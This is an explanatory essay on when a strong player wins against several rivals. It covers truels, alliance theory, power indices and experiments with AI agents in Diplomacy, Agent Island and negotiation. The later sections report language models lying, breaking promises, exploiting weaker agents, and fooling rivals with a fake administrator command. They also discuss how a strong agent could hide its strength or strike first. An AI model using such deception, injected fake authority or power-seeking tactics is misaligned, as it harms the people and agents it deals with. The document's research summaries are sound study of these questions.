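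Suppose an empire has strength 10, four discontented cities have strength 3 each, and a foreign expedition has strength 1. In Tullock's formula with r = 3, a city that rebels alone has a 2.6% chance of winning, and the foreigners alone have a 0.1% chance. If all four cities rebel together, their chance is 63.3%, and if the foreigners join them, it rises to 68.7%. The foreigners' own fighting strength adds only about 5 percentage points. But if the cities would never have united without them, their arrival raises a rebelling city's chance of victory from 2.6% to 68.7%.

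We can't tell which of these is closer to the truth in Mexico, because we don't know whether Tlaxcala and its neighbours would have organised a successful uprising without Cortés. Either way, coordination among many people decided the result, and the Spanish benefited by joining an existing conflict and helping to direct it. The conquest is therefore a poor example of a few skilled people defeating a coordinated majority.

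Pizarro and Cortés also took over their enemies' organisations by each holding an emperor hostage and giving orders through him. This let a few hundred men control people who would have overwhelmed them in battle. Pizarro later allied with some of the Inca generals to take the city of Cuzco. Afonso also depended on local allies, whom he found by exploiting quarrels between his opponents.

The same methods could have worked against the Europeans, who were also badly divided. Cortés was acting illegally, and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the Spanish factions against each other and won. He thinks the conquerors' cunning is part of the answer, but he gives more weight to other causes and assumes that the Spaniards stayed united where it mattered. When Cortés defeated the larger Spanish force sent to arrest him, the survivors joined his army.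 His local allies fared worse, because the Spanish later broke their treaties with them and took control of the whole region.

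## What happens to the strongest player when there are more than two sides?

Greater strength normally helps in a fight between two sides, but being the strongest can become a handicap when there are three or more, because the others can choose whom to fight. Cortés, for example, found allies partly because the Aztecs were the strongest power in the region, which gave their neighbours a common enemy.

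### The truel

The simplest model is the truel, a duel among three players who each choose their target. Math Goes Pop's *Martin Gardner and the Three Way Duel* (2009) works through a well-known version. White hits his target a third of the time, Gray hits two-thirds of the time, and Black never misses. They take turns shooting in that order until one man is left. Each knows how accurate the others are, and anyone may miss on purpose.

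To find White's best first move, we start with the duel at the end, when he faces one opponent and it is his turn. Against Black he gets a single shot, so his chance of winning is 1/3. Against Gray he may get several. If w is his chance of winning, he either hits at once, or both men miss and the duel starts again:

w = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) × w

This gives w = 3/7, or 43%.

While all three are alive, Gray and Black shoot at each other, and nobody shoots at White. Black shoots at Gray because whoever he leaves alive gets the next shot at him, and White is the worse marksman. Gray shoots at Black because if he shot White or missed on purpose, Black would kill him on the next turn.

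Suppose that White misses on purpose. Two times in three, Gray then kills Black, and White has the first shot in a duel with Gray. Otherwise Black kills Gray, and White has one shot at Black. The three men's chances of winning are:

White: 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or 39.7%

Gray: 2/3 × 4/7 = 8/21, or 38.1%

Black: 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, or 22.2%

The man who never misses is the least likely to survive, and the worst shot is the most likely.

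White would do worse if he tried to hit someone. If he shot Black, Gray would shoot at him next, and White would have to survive that shot before he could fight Gray on the usual terms. His chance of winning would be:

1/3 × 1/3 × 3/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, or 31.2%

If he hits Gray, Black will certainly kill him, so when he aims at Gray he can survive only if he misses, and his chance of survival is 2/3 × 25/63 = 26.5%.

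### Which rules help the best shot?

The puzzle favours White by letting him shoot first, and small changes to the rules give very different results. These are the three men's chances of winning under six sets of rules, with the same accuracies throughout:

| Rule | White (1/3) | Gray (2/3) | Black (always hits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Gray and Black fire in turn | 39.7% | 38.1% | 22.2% |
| Same order, but nobody may miss on purpose | 31.2% | 54.0% | 14.8% |
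| Everyone fires at once in each round | 77.8% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Fixed order in which Black fires before Gray | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
| A randomly chosen survivor fires each time | 29.2% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Same, but everyone picks targets at random | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Forbidding deliberate misses hurts White and helps Gray. It doesn't help Black, because White now shoots at him. Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019), in *Truels and strategies for survival*, simulated a million truels for each of many combinations of accuracies and found that the option to shoot into the air greatly widens the range of accuracies for which the weakest player is most likely to win.

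If everyone fires at once, Black always kills Gray in the first round, but he survives the two shots aimed at him only 2 times in 9. In 7% of these truels, nobody survives.

Black gains most from shooting before Gray, because he then kills Gray immediately and White has only one chance in three of stopping him. If the players draw lots for a fixed order, Black shoots before Gray half the time, and his overall chance of winning is 44%, the highest of the three. But this depends on his perfect aim. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* gives an example in which the players also draw lots but have accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40%. The weakest player wins 48% of the time and the strongest only 33%.

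In 1954, the economist Martin Shubik proposed the version in which chance decides who fires next. Black shoots at Gray, while Gray and White shoot at Black. Black's accuracy is 1, and Gray's and White's accuracies add up to 1, so Black has an even chance of hitting Gray before someone hits him. In a duel with random turns, a player's chance of winning is his share of the total accuracy, so Black then has a 3/4 chance of beating White. His overall chance of winning is therefore 1/2 × 3/4, or 37.5%.

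Black is the favourite here only because the others are fairly weak. In Shubik's version, a player who never misses has the best chance of winning if the weakest player's accuracy, c, is below about 41% and the middle player's is below 1/(1 + c). Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, use accuracies of 100%, 80% and 50%. Those players' chances of winning are 29%, 35% and 36% respectively, the reverse of their order of skill.

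They also adapted the game to model persuasion, so that a player who "hits" an opponent converts him instead of killing him. With the same accuracies, the most persuasive opinion becomes the most likely to win, at 39% against 38% and 23% for the other two. A convert strengthens the side that won him over, so an early success is worth more than in the lethal game, where the best shooter is still alone after killing someone.

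The most accurate player does worse as more players join. Amengual and Toral simulated random-turn shooting games among players of widely varying accuracy. With three players, those with perfect aim won most often on average. With four, those with about 45% accuracy did best. The most successful accuracy fell towards zero as the number of players grew, because everyone else aimed at the best shot.

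*Truel in the Sun* (2020) reports that the game theorists Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams surveyed many kinds of truel in 1997 and concluded that slight changes in the rules can change the best way to play, but that the weakness of the best marksman is a robust result. This is right as a warning, though the best marksman is the favourite under three reasonable sets of rules in the table.

Even when three players shoot in a fixed order, there can be more than one stable outcome. Suppose their accuracies are 80%, 90% and 100%, the two more accurate players go first, and everyone loses if all three pass in a row. If the two more accurate players shoot at each other, the best shot wins only 2% of the time. But if they both pass, the weakest player has to shoot at one of them, and in one stable outcome of this kind the best shot wins 75% of the time. The best shot's weakness therefore depends partly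 on the two strongest players failing to cooperate.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

White and Gray both shoot at Black without having agreed to. Scholars of international politics call it balancing when weaker parties combine against the strongest, and bandwagoning when they join it. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states tend to balance, because no government stands above them and the strongest state is the one most able to threaten them.

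Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), which mainly studies alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, found that states allied against a threatening state (balancing) far more often than they allied with it (bandwagoning). They balanced against whichever state threatened them most, and threat depended on distance, offensive weapons and apparent intentions as well as on power. This helps explain why most of Western Europe sided with the United States against the Soviet Union, which was weaker but much nearer.

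When nobody in a truel ever misses, the players are equally skilled, and who survives can depend on whom each player dislikes most. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) assumes that each player wants above all to survive, but also dislikes one opponent more than the other. If the players fire in a fixed order for two or more rounds, exactly one survives. When one player is nobody's main enemy, that player is always the survivor.

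Other scholars have found much less balancing than Walt did. Randall Schweller objected in 1994 that Walt had treated bandwagoning as giving in to a threat, although states often join the stronger side to share in the gains. Italy did so in June 1940, declaring war on France once Germany had nearly beaten it. The historian Paul Schroeder argued the same year as Schweller that European states had often hidden from threats or joined the stronger side instead of balancing.

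In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Jack Levy and William Thompson studied five centuries of great-power alliances. They found that coalitions often formed against the leading power within Europe, where a dominant army could take its neighbours' land, but much less often against the leading naval power. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and colleagues studied eight international systems spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards a balance of power. The Chinese state of Qin, for example, conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC.

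We can't give a single rate because it depends on which states a researcher counts and what counts as joining. The European record may also make balancing look more effective than it is, since Europe has five centuries of data partly because no one power conquered it. Where balancing fails completely, as it did in China, one power absorbs the others and there are no more alliances to count.

The same states can support the strongest player and then join a coalition against it within a year or two. Austria and Prussia sent troops to support Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812. After the invasion failed, both changed sides, and in October 1813 they helped defeat him at Leipzig. They had already known he was dangerous, but now a coalition against him had a better chance of winning.

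### Pivotal players

Shubik also helped to create a measure that makes the strongest player look much better off. He and the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1954, the same year as his truel. They imagined the members of a committee joining a coalition one at a time. The pivotal player is the one whose joining turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A player's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that player is pivotal:

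index of player i = (orders in which i is pivotal) / n!

Here n! is the number of ways to arrange n players. Exactly one player is pivotal in each order, so the indices add up to 1.

Suppose there is one major player and n − 1 minor ones. The major wins with any one ally, and the minors can win without it only if they all unite. If the major joins first, it has no ally yet, so it isn't pivotal. If it joins last, the minors have already won. In every other position, its arrival decides the matter. It is equally likely to be in any of the n positions, so its index is:

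(n − 2) / n

With five players, the major player has 3/5 of the power, and the four minor players share the remaining 2/5, or 1/10 each. We can represent this game by giving the major player 3 votes and each minor player 1, with 4 of the 7 votes needed to win. The major player has 43% of the votes but 60% of the power, three times the baseline share of one in five.

The advantage grows with the number of minors, since it is harder for all of them to unite. The major's index is 5/7 with seven players but only 1/3 with three, the same as each minor's, because any two players can beat the third. A party with 49% of the votes therefore has the same index as a party with 2% if the third party has the other 49%.

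The agent from the first section, with strength 3 against six rivals of strength 1, is in a slightly weaker position. If a coalition needs more than half of the total strength of 9 to win, the agent needs two allies, and five rivals can win without it. The agent is pivotal when it joins third, fourth or fifth of seven, so its index is 3/7, or 43%, which is more than its one-third share of the strength.

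The index treats every order as equally likely, so it assumes that the minors are as willing to join the major as to join one another. If they always refuse to join it, the major always comes last and is never pivotal. The index also assumes that a coalition with enough votes is certain to win and stays together, which is more realistic in a parliament than in a war.

### Valuable partner or common target

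The strongest player gains in the voting game but loses in the truel, where everyone else does better by attacking it. An important difference is that winners in the voting game can share the prize, so the others can do better by joining the strongest player. A truel has one survivor, so Black has nothing to offer White. In the five-player voting game, suppose the winning coalition divides 100 units of money. Four united minors would get 25 each, so the major can break their alliance by offering one of them 30 and keeping 70.

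A weaker player will join a stronger one only if it believes the stronger one will keep its promises. Once the other rivals are beaten, though, a much stronger partner may have little reason to do so. The Spanish, for example, broke their treaties with Cortés's allies. A strong player can therefore recruit allies more easily if it can make binding promises.

The same problem weakens alliances against the strongest player. Suppose four minors agree to resist the major, and each has a 90% chance of keeping the agreement. If they decide independently, the chance that all four hold out is 0.9^4, or 66%, so the major finds the one ally it needs about a third of the time. With six minors, the chance that all of them hold out falls to 53%.

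Communication helps the rivals agree on a target, but it doesn't give them a reason to keep their word. Bossert and colleagues find that when all three players in a truel choose simultaneously whether to fire, an agreement to hold fire is stable as long as someone can enforce it. Without enforcement, holding fire is never an equilibrium in the games they study, which last a fixed number of rounds. Kilgour and Brams also find that pacts are fragile, but that an indefinite number of rounds can deter shooting because nobody can plan to fire the last shot.

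Rivals may also need to agree on how much to arm, though agreeing doesn't always help them. *Alliances and strategic advantage in contests* (2025) analyses a model in which two allies face a lone player. If the lone player attacks first, the allies gain a strategic advantage only if they decide jointly how much to arm. If the allies attack first and the lone player responds, the allies gain that advantage only by deciding separately.

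Rivals can gang up on the strongest player only if they know who that is. Amengual and Toral point out that if everyone chooses targets at random in the random-turn game, each player's chance of winning is proportional to their accuracy. This is Tullock's contest success function with r = 1. For the three men in the puzzle, random targeting raises Black's chance of winning from 37.5% to 50%.

The effect is far larger with seven players. Suppose that the agent from the first section hits three times as often as each of its six rivals. If everyone picks targets at random, it wins 33% of the time. If all six rivals aim at it, its chance is that of the earlier lone fighter who faces all his opponents at once:

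3/9 × 3/8 × 3/7 × 3/6 × 3/5 × 3/4 = 1.2%

The agent's share rises 19 percentage points above the 14.3% baseline when nobody recognises its skill and falls 13 points below it when everyone does.

A player who can't hide their strength may prefer to be weaker. In Shubik's truel, Black could raise his chance of winning from 37.5% to nearly 42% by reducing his accuracy from 100% to just below White's 33%. Ferguson lets three players choose their accuracies in turn, each knowing the earlier choices. In Shubik's version, the first chooses 50%, the second 100%, and the third slightly less than 50%. The third player is the weakest but has the best chance of winning, at 5/12. When the weakest player fires first and the strongest last, however, the choices are about 20%, 47% and 100%, and the other two are inaccurate enough that the player with perfect aim has the best chance, at 42%.

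Real parties can also gain by looking weaker than they are. Dorraki and colleagues describe a legal study that used the truel to model lobbying. In that model, the strongest interest group presents itself as a victim of unfair treatment so that legislators will help it instead of its rivals.

Finally, a strong player can avoid becoming the common target by acting before the others. In the original puzzle, Black's chance of winning rises from 22% to 67% if he shoots before Gray. The agent in the seven-player case would need a bigger head start. If it eliminated three rivals before the other three responded, its chance of winning would rise from 1.2% to 22.5%. If it eliminated four, its chance would be 45%, and with five, 75%. Rivals may also attack earlier if they can see that a player is able to strike first, so speed helps most when they don't expect it.

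### A formal definition of power

The same strong player can have a 1% or a 33% chance of winning, depending on what the others do, so a useful measure of power has to take their behaviour into account. Jacob Stavrianos and his mentor, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, proposed one in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, an online post published under their usernames, midco and TurnTrout (2021). Their measure extends Turner's earlier definition of power for a single agent, which was roughly the ability to achieve many different goals. They wanted a way to reason about when AI agents disempower people.

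For a single agent, they take a set of possible goals, work out the best reward the agent could get under each one, and average the results. With several players, the best reward also depends on the others, so the definition holds the others' strategies fixed:

POWER(i, σ) = average over t of [ max over a of f_i(t, a, σ_−i) ]

Here t is player i's goal, a is an action available to that player, σ_−i stands for everyone else's strategies, and the function f_i gives player i's expected reward. POWER therefore measures how well a player could do by choosing the best action for each goal, whether or not the player chooses it.

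Stavrianos and Turner prove that if the players' rewards in a game always add up to the same total, c, then the sum of everyone's POWER is at least c. It equals c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. This is because a player's best action is worth at least as much as the action they actually take, so the sum of the best rewards can't be less than the sum of the actual rewards, which is c. The two sums are equal only if every player is already taking a best action.

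In the truel, each man's only goal is to be the last survivor, and exactly one achieves it, so c is 1. When all three play well, POWER is 39.7% for White, 38.1% for Gray and 22.2% for Black, a total of 100%. If White makes the mistake of shooting at Black on his first turn, his own POWER stays at 39.7%, because he could still have missed on purpose. Gray's rises to 54.0% and Black's falls to 14.8%, so the total is 108.5%. The extra 8.5 points are the chance of winning that White gives up. The total counts them twice, once for White, because he could have kept them, and once for his opponents, because they benefit from his mistake.

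As players improve, they leave fewer mistakes for others to exploit, and their total POWER falls towards c. Once it reaches c, one player can gain POWER only if others lose it. Stavrianos and Turner call this power-scarcity. They proved it only for games with a constant total payoff, but they suspect that a weaker version holds when players' goals partly conflict.

A commenter on the post, adamShimi, objected that the conclusion was fairly obvious and that the definition requires knowing what the other players will do. The second objection matters more in a real conflict, where predicting whether rivals will unite is the hard part. Kokotajlo, whose essay on Cortés appeared earlier, disliked that total POWER is greatest when everyone plays badly, since people don't become more powerful in any useful sense by all becoming less competent. He suggested measuring each player's share of the total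 instead. Turner replied that the result reflects a real effect, since bad play gives opponents opportunities.

The definition also covers only what one player could do alone. In the five-player voting game, suppose the major has allied with two of the minors. One ally can't stop the major by leaving, because the major would still have the other, but the two could stop it by leaving together and joining the remaining two minors. They get some credit for this under the Shapley-Shubik index but none under POWER.

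Turner notes that the definition also omits the power a player gains by committing first. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. The definition takes the other driver's strategy as fixed, so it can't measure the power to change that strategy.

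## How often does a stronger AI win against several rivals?

In theory, a strong player can do very well or very badly against several rivals, depending on whether they unite against it. Experiments with AI players show what happens in practice. Programs can play many games under fixed rules, so we can compare their win rate with the baseline share.

Much of the evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for a map of Europe. Each player begins with three or four of the map's 34 supply centres and one army or fleet for each centre. A player who controls 18 centres wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support any other unit, even a rival's, and players can hardly win without support from rivals.

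Many games end in a draw, and the survivors share the win. Under one common rule, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores always add to 100%, so seven equal players would average 14.3%, the baseline share.

### SearchBot against six humans

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, a program that plays the version of Diplomacy without messages. The researchers first trained a model, the "blueprint", to imitate the players in 46,148 human games. On each turn, SearchBot uses the blueprint to list likely moves for all seven players. It then looks for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player would gain much by moving differently, and plays its own part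 of that equilibrium.

SearchBot played 116 games against humans on a popular Diplomacy website, using anonymous accounts. Its average score was 26.6% (standard error 3.2 points), 12 points above the baseline share. It ranked 17th among the site's 901 players of this version of the game.

SearchBot won 16 of those 116 games outright (13.8%), drew 43, and lost 57. Even if a human won every game that SearchBot lost, the average human opponent won only 8.2% of the games. An average player's chance of an outright win was well below one in seven (14.3%) because so many games ended in draws.

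The draws show one way coordination limits a strong player. Gray and colleagues note that experienced players often work together to stop anyone from reaching 18 centres. SearchBot still did well in these games, averaging about 35%, which is close to what each player gets in a three-way draw.

### One agent against six copies of another

Gray and colleagues also put one SearchBot among six copies of another program, and then one copy of that program among six SearchBots. DipNet is an earlier program that imitates humans, and DipNet RL is DipNet with further training by trial and error. BRBot plays whatever would work best if everyone else followed the blueprint. The last column shows the score we would expect if each program had a fixed strength in Tullock's formula with r = 1. We estimated the strengths from SearchBot's score among six copies of the other program.

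| Other program | One SearchBot among six copies of it | One copy of it among six SearchBots | Score the formula predicts for that copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 51.1% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| DipNet RL | 35.2% | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| Blueprint | 52.7% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| BRBot | 17.2% | 11.1% | 11.8% |

A single SearchBot got about half the points against six DipNets, even though the six could have teamed up against it. Against six copies of Albert, an older program that follows hand-written rules, it averaged 69.3%.

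The formula is about right for BRBot, but the other three programs did much worse among six SearchBots than it predicts. Part of the reason may be the scoring, which squares the number of centres and so exaggerates differences. A weak player may also suffer more when every opponent is good at exploiting mistakes. In either case, a single number for a program's strength in this game doesn't carry over from one set of opponents to another.

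BRBot averaged 69.3% against six copies of the blueprint, more than SearchBot's 52.7%, because it was designed specifically to exploit those opponents. But against six SearchBots, it scored below the baseline share.

Expert humans also struggled when outnumbered by copies of SearchBot. Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, played 35 games against six copies of each program. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. The SearchBot score is less than half the 14.3% that each player would average among seven equals.

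SearchBot's lead didn't last. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) put it in games with a mix of mostly newer programs, and it averaged 7%.

### A strong program that couldn't play with people

Bakhtin and colleagues also tested DORA, a program that had learned Diplomacy entirely by playing against itself. The same method had earlier produced superhuman play in a two-player version of the game, but in games with six humans, DORA averaged 13%, slightly below the baseline share.

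In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find a strategy that does not lose on average against anyone. This guarantee does not hold when players need to cooperate. Copies of a program can develop habits about whom to support and when, and humans who don't share those habits won't respond the way the copies did.

To avoid this, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a new program, Diplodocus, to value its plans as follows:

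value = expected score − λ × distance from human play

The larger λ is, the more the program imitates people instead of playing for the highest score. During its search, Diplodocus models players as having various values of λ, but it chooses its own moves with a very small one. It therefore predicts that opponents will play somewhat like humans, while it plays to win.

They then held a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six humans, all anonymous. The humans knew that one player was a program but not which one. Bakhtin and colleagues paid them by the hour, so that they had less reason to cheat by colluding. Each of four programs played 50 games:

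| Program | Average score | Standard error | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot (new version) | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 | 32 |

The human who ranked second averaged 25% over 13 games, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. In this game, even the strongest participants scored only about twice the baseline share.

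Three experts also reviewed the programs' moves without knowing which program had made them. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus. Because rivals in this game choose whom to help, being a good partner may be part of being a strong player.

### How many games does it take to see an advantage?

A standard error of 4 points after 50 games implies a standard deviation of about 28 points per game. About 20 games are therefore enough to distinguish a true average of 27% from the baseline share by two standard errors. Distinguishing Diplodocus-High's 27% from BRBot's 23% would take about 400 games each.

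A stronger player can take far longer to come out ahead in poker, where the luck of the cards is a bigger obstacle than the number of opponents. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus (2019) plays six-player poker, which Bakhtin and colleagues describe as a highly adversarial game in which self-play has worked with more than two players. The rules forbid collusion, so a strong player's five opponents may not form a coalition against it.

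A small advantage in skill is hard to see in one evening of poker but almost certain to show over a career. Suppose a player gains an average of 0.05 big blinds a hand (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes), with a standard deviation of 10 big blinds a hand. After 1,000 hands, the player is ahead only about 56% of the time. After 160,000 hands, the average gain is twice its standard error, and the player is ahead about 98% of the time.

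### Cicero and its many copies

Cicero, which Meta researchers introduced in 2022, plays the full version of Diplomacy and negotiates in English. In its original test in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*).

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 new games between Cicero and humans, and Cicero won 20 of them. Each game had only two to four humans, and separate instances of Cicero took the remaining seats. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats in total, so it would have won about 59% of the games, or 14 of 24, if it had been no better than the humans. An equally skilled Cicero would win 20 or more games about 1% of the time, so Cicero probably was better, but its advantage was smaller than 20 wins in 24 games suggests.

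Instances of Cicero together won 83% of the games. Each instance won 20% of its games on average, while each human won at most 6%. A single instance's win rate was only about 6 points above the baseline share, partly because most of its opponents were other instances of Cicero.

The humans had some chance to treat Cicero differently, because they knew a program was playing and could usually identify it by the end of a game. They also marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to one another. Cicero still did better than they did. When playing Austria, for example, it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, while the humans averaged 1.0.

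Cicero's advantage apparently came from tactics rather than persuasion. Human players adopted moves they hadn't planned 21% of the time when another human suggested them and 11% of the time when Cicero did.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which all seven players were versions of Cicero, three of which could send messages. The most useful kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres. The effect of starting position can hide a difference in skill or be mistaken for one, so a fair test has to rotate the starting positions or adjust for them.

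### Agent Island

In Diplomacy, good tactics on the map can make up for poor persuasion, but players in *Agent Island*, the seven-player game of persuasion and elimination introduced earlier, can win only through other players' votes. Murphy modelled the game on the television show *Survivor* and published results in May 2026 from 999 games among 49 language models.

The game has five elimination rounds. In each round, every remaining player chooses another for a private conversation. Everyone then makes a speech to the group and votes in secret, and the player with the most votes is eliminated. The five eliminated players choose the winner from the two who remain, so a finalist needs votes from players it may have helped eliminate.

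GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%. That is 30 percentage points above the baseline share of 14.3%, with a standard error of 4 points. Its estimated skill was 5.64, and GPT-5.2 was second with 3.10.

Random selection gave GPT-5.5 many weak opponents, including models with skills as low as 0.14. If all six rivals had been as good as GPT-5.2, the Plackett-Luce formula would have given GPT-5.5 a winning chance of 5.64 / (5.64 + 6 × 3.10), or 23%, which is 9 points above the baseline share. GPT-5.5's record reflects its lead over the models available in May 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

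Each player also had an anonymous name, such as a random group of letters, so rivals couldn't target GPT-5.5 for its reputation, as gunmen in a truel target the best shot when they all know who it is. If the other six had known which player was GPT-5.5 and agreed to remove it, they could have voted it out in the first round, however persuasive it was. The 45% is therefore its chance of winning when rivals can judge it only by what it does during the game.

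Players did form coalitions. In one published game, a player noticed that two rivals had used almost the same phrases in their speeches and publicly accused them of coordinating. Both denied it but voted to remove the accuser, who was eliminated with the help of a third player's vote. The two rivals then voted the same way in the two remaining elimination rounds and reached the final.

Models may also have favoured finalists from their own provider. This preference averaged 8.3 points across providers, but it was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and only 3.7 points for Anthropic's, a result that could have been chance. The names were anonymous, so the voters were presumably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning.

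Voters' preference for finalists from their own provider could have added to GPT-5.5's wins, because OpenAI had many models in the games. Suppose a finalist has a 50% chance of getting each of the five votes. If two of the voters come from its own provider and are 15.7 percentage points more likely to choose it, its chance of winning the final rises from 50% to 62%, although it plays no better.

Murphy also cautions that the models had nothing at stake, so they might behave differently in a more serious contest.

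### Language models play Diplomacy

Everyone in Diplomacy can see the map, so a leading player can't hide its lead. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets language models play the full game without special training. Each model they tested played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. They scored the tested model on how long it survived, how many supply centres it held and how quickly it won.

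Larger models generally scored higher. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, and Gemma-3-12B came last with 29.4. But results varied so much from game to game that the confidence intervals of many models overlapped, and 20 games were too few to rank the top models reliably. The models also played only France, so we can't tell how they would do from a weaker position.

Negotiation seemed to reduce the strongest model's advantage. Without messages, o3 beat the second-placed model, Kimi-K2, by 3.1 points. With messages, its lead was 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships with other players made it less likely to take their territory.

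They also report that other players' goodwill towards a model usually fell as its forces grew, as we would expect if weaker players balance against the strongest. However, according to its caption, the chart they cite for this shows how the growing power rated the other players. It may therefore show that successful models came to see everyone as an enemy, not that everyone turned against them. Both can happen together, but only the second would be evidence of balancing.

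To see whether a threatened player could break up an opposing coalition, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which all six of Turkey's rivals considered it an enemy. Several models took turns playing Turkey and tried to improve these relationships with messages. Lying worked in 11% of attempts, and a fake command from an administrator telling the recipient to obey worked in 31%. Mistral-Small, a small model, played all six rivals, and other models might be harder to fool.

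Coalitions of language models may also break up without any such effort. Duffy and colleagues used another model to judge whether players had kept their promises. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke about 19% of its defensive promises, such as agreements not to attack, and Kimi-K2 broke 49%. If six allies each independently kept a promise at Gemini's rate, all six would keep it 28% of the time, compared with less than 2% at Kimi's rate.

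### A better prompt

The largest improvement in the Diplomacy experiments came from changing a small model's instructions. Language models often ordered their units to stay put, which wastes turns. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt in three stages, each more aggressive than the last, and in the final version they told the model that holding still would never win. Devstral-Small, playing France, went from 3 wins in 10 games to 9 in 10.

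Ten games is a small sample, but if the prompt had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in only about 1 in 100 comparisons. The estimated gain of 60 percentage points is twice GPT-5.5's advantage over the baseline share in *Agent Island*, though the true gain could be much smaller or somewhat larger.

The same model can therefore be an ordinary player or a dominant one, depending on its setup. Comparisons between models are also less certain as a result, because the losing model may improve more with a better prompt than the winner would.

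### What stronger agents gain in bargaining

Bargaining usually has no single winner, so we look at how much each party gets. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiations among over 30 language models, with up to ten agents at a time. The agents divided items, bargained over treaties or decided which shared projects to fund. The researchers measured each model's general capability mainly by its rating on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

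More capable agents made better agreements overall but also took more from weaker ones, so the weaker party can lose even when the total grows. For example, if a more capable agent raises the value of a deal from 100 to 110 but takes 60% of it instead of 50%, the other side gets 44 instead of 50. Zhang and colleagues found that the change from fair to exploitative play occurs among current leading models.

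This kind of judgement needs a definition of fairness. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, uses the Nash bargaining solution for two of the games, which is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. If two parties can divide 100 in any way and get nothing without a deal, the solution is an even split, because 50 × 50 is 2,500 while 60 × 40 is 2,400. With more such parties, each gets the baseline share.

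The rules of the negotiation affected how much a stronger agent could take. According to Zhang and colleagues, differences in capability had more stable effects in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. In the thesis, however, the strongest signs of exploitation appeared in dividing items and negotiating diplomatic accords, while funding shared projects depended more on whether the agents could coordinate when money was scarce. The two accounts may use different measures or experiments, so we should be careful about calling any type of negotiation safe for weaker parties.

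When the parties' interests conflicted strongly, gains no longer rose steadily with capability, according to another abstract of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably improve its results either.

The thesis's most relevant evidence on whether rivals can restrain a strong agent comes from preliminary experiments with more than two agents. The advantages of capability sometimes grew with more parties, partly through coalitions. This result fits the voting game in which a major player gains by offering an ally part of the prize, but it is the opposite of what happens in a truel. The evidence is too limited to show whether adding rivals more often increases or reduces a strong agent's advantage.

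### When the more capable negotiator gets less

Other studies suggest that general capability is a poor predictor of who gets the better deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 buyer-seller negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew the level of demand for the product.

Capability greatly affected the quality of the deals. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. But a model's provider was a better predictor of who benefited than its capability was. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The best Qwen model was the weakest seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27% of the gains.

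The instructions mattered even more. Liang and Xu told each agent how patient to be, meaning how much value it should expect to lose with each round of delay. In the standard model of two parties who take turns making offers, the party that goes first gets:

share = (1 − δ_2) / (1 − δ_1·δ_2)

Here δ_1 and δ_2 are the fractions of the deal's value that the first and second parties keep after each round. If the first party keeps 90% and the second 80%, the first gets 71% of the gains. If we swap these percentages, the first gets 36%.

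In Liang and Xu's experiment, the patience settings explained 90% of the variation that the design produced in how gains were divided. A company can tell its agent to act patiently even if the company itself cannot wait, so this advantage is easy to adopt. But if both sides adopt it, neither is more patient than the other.

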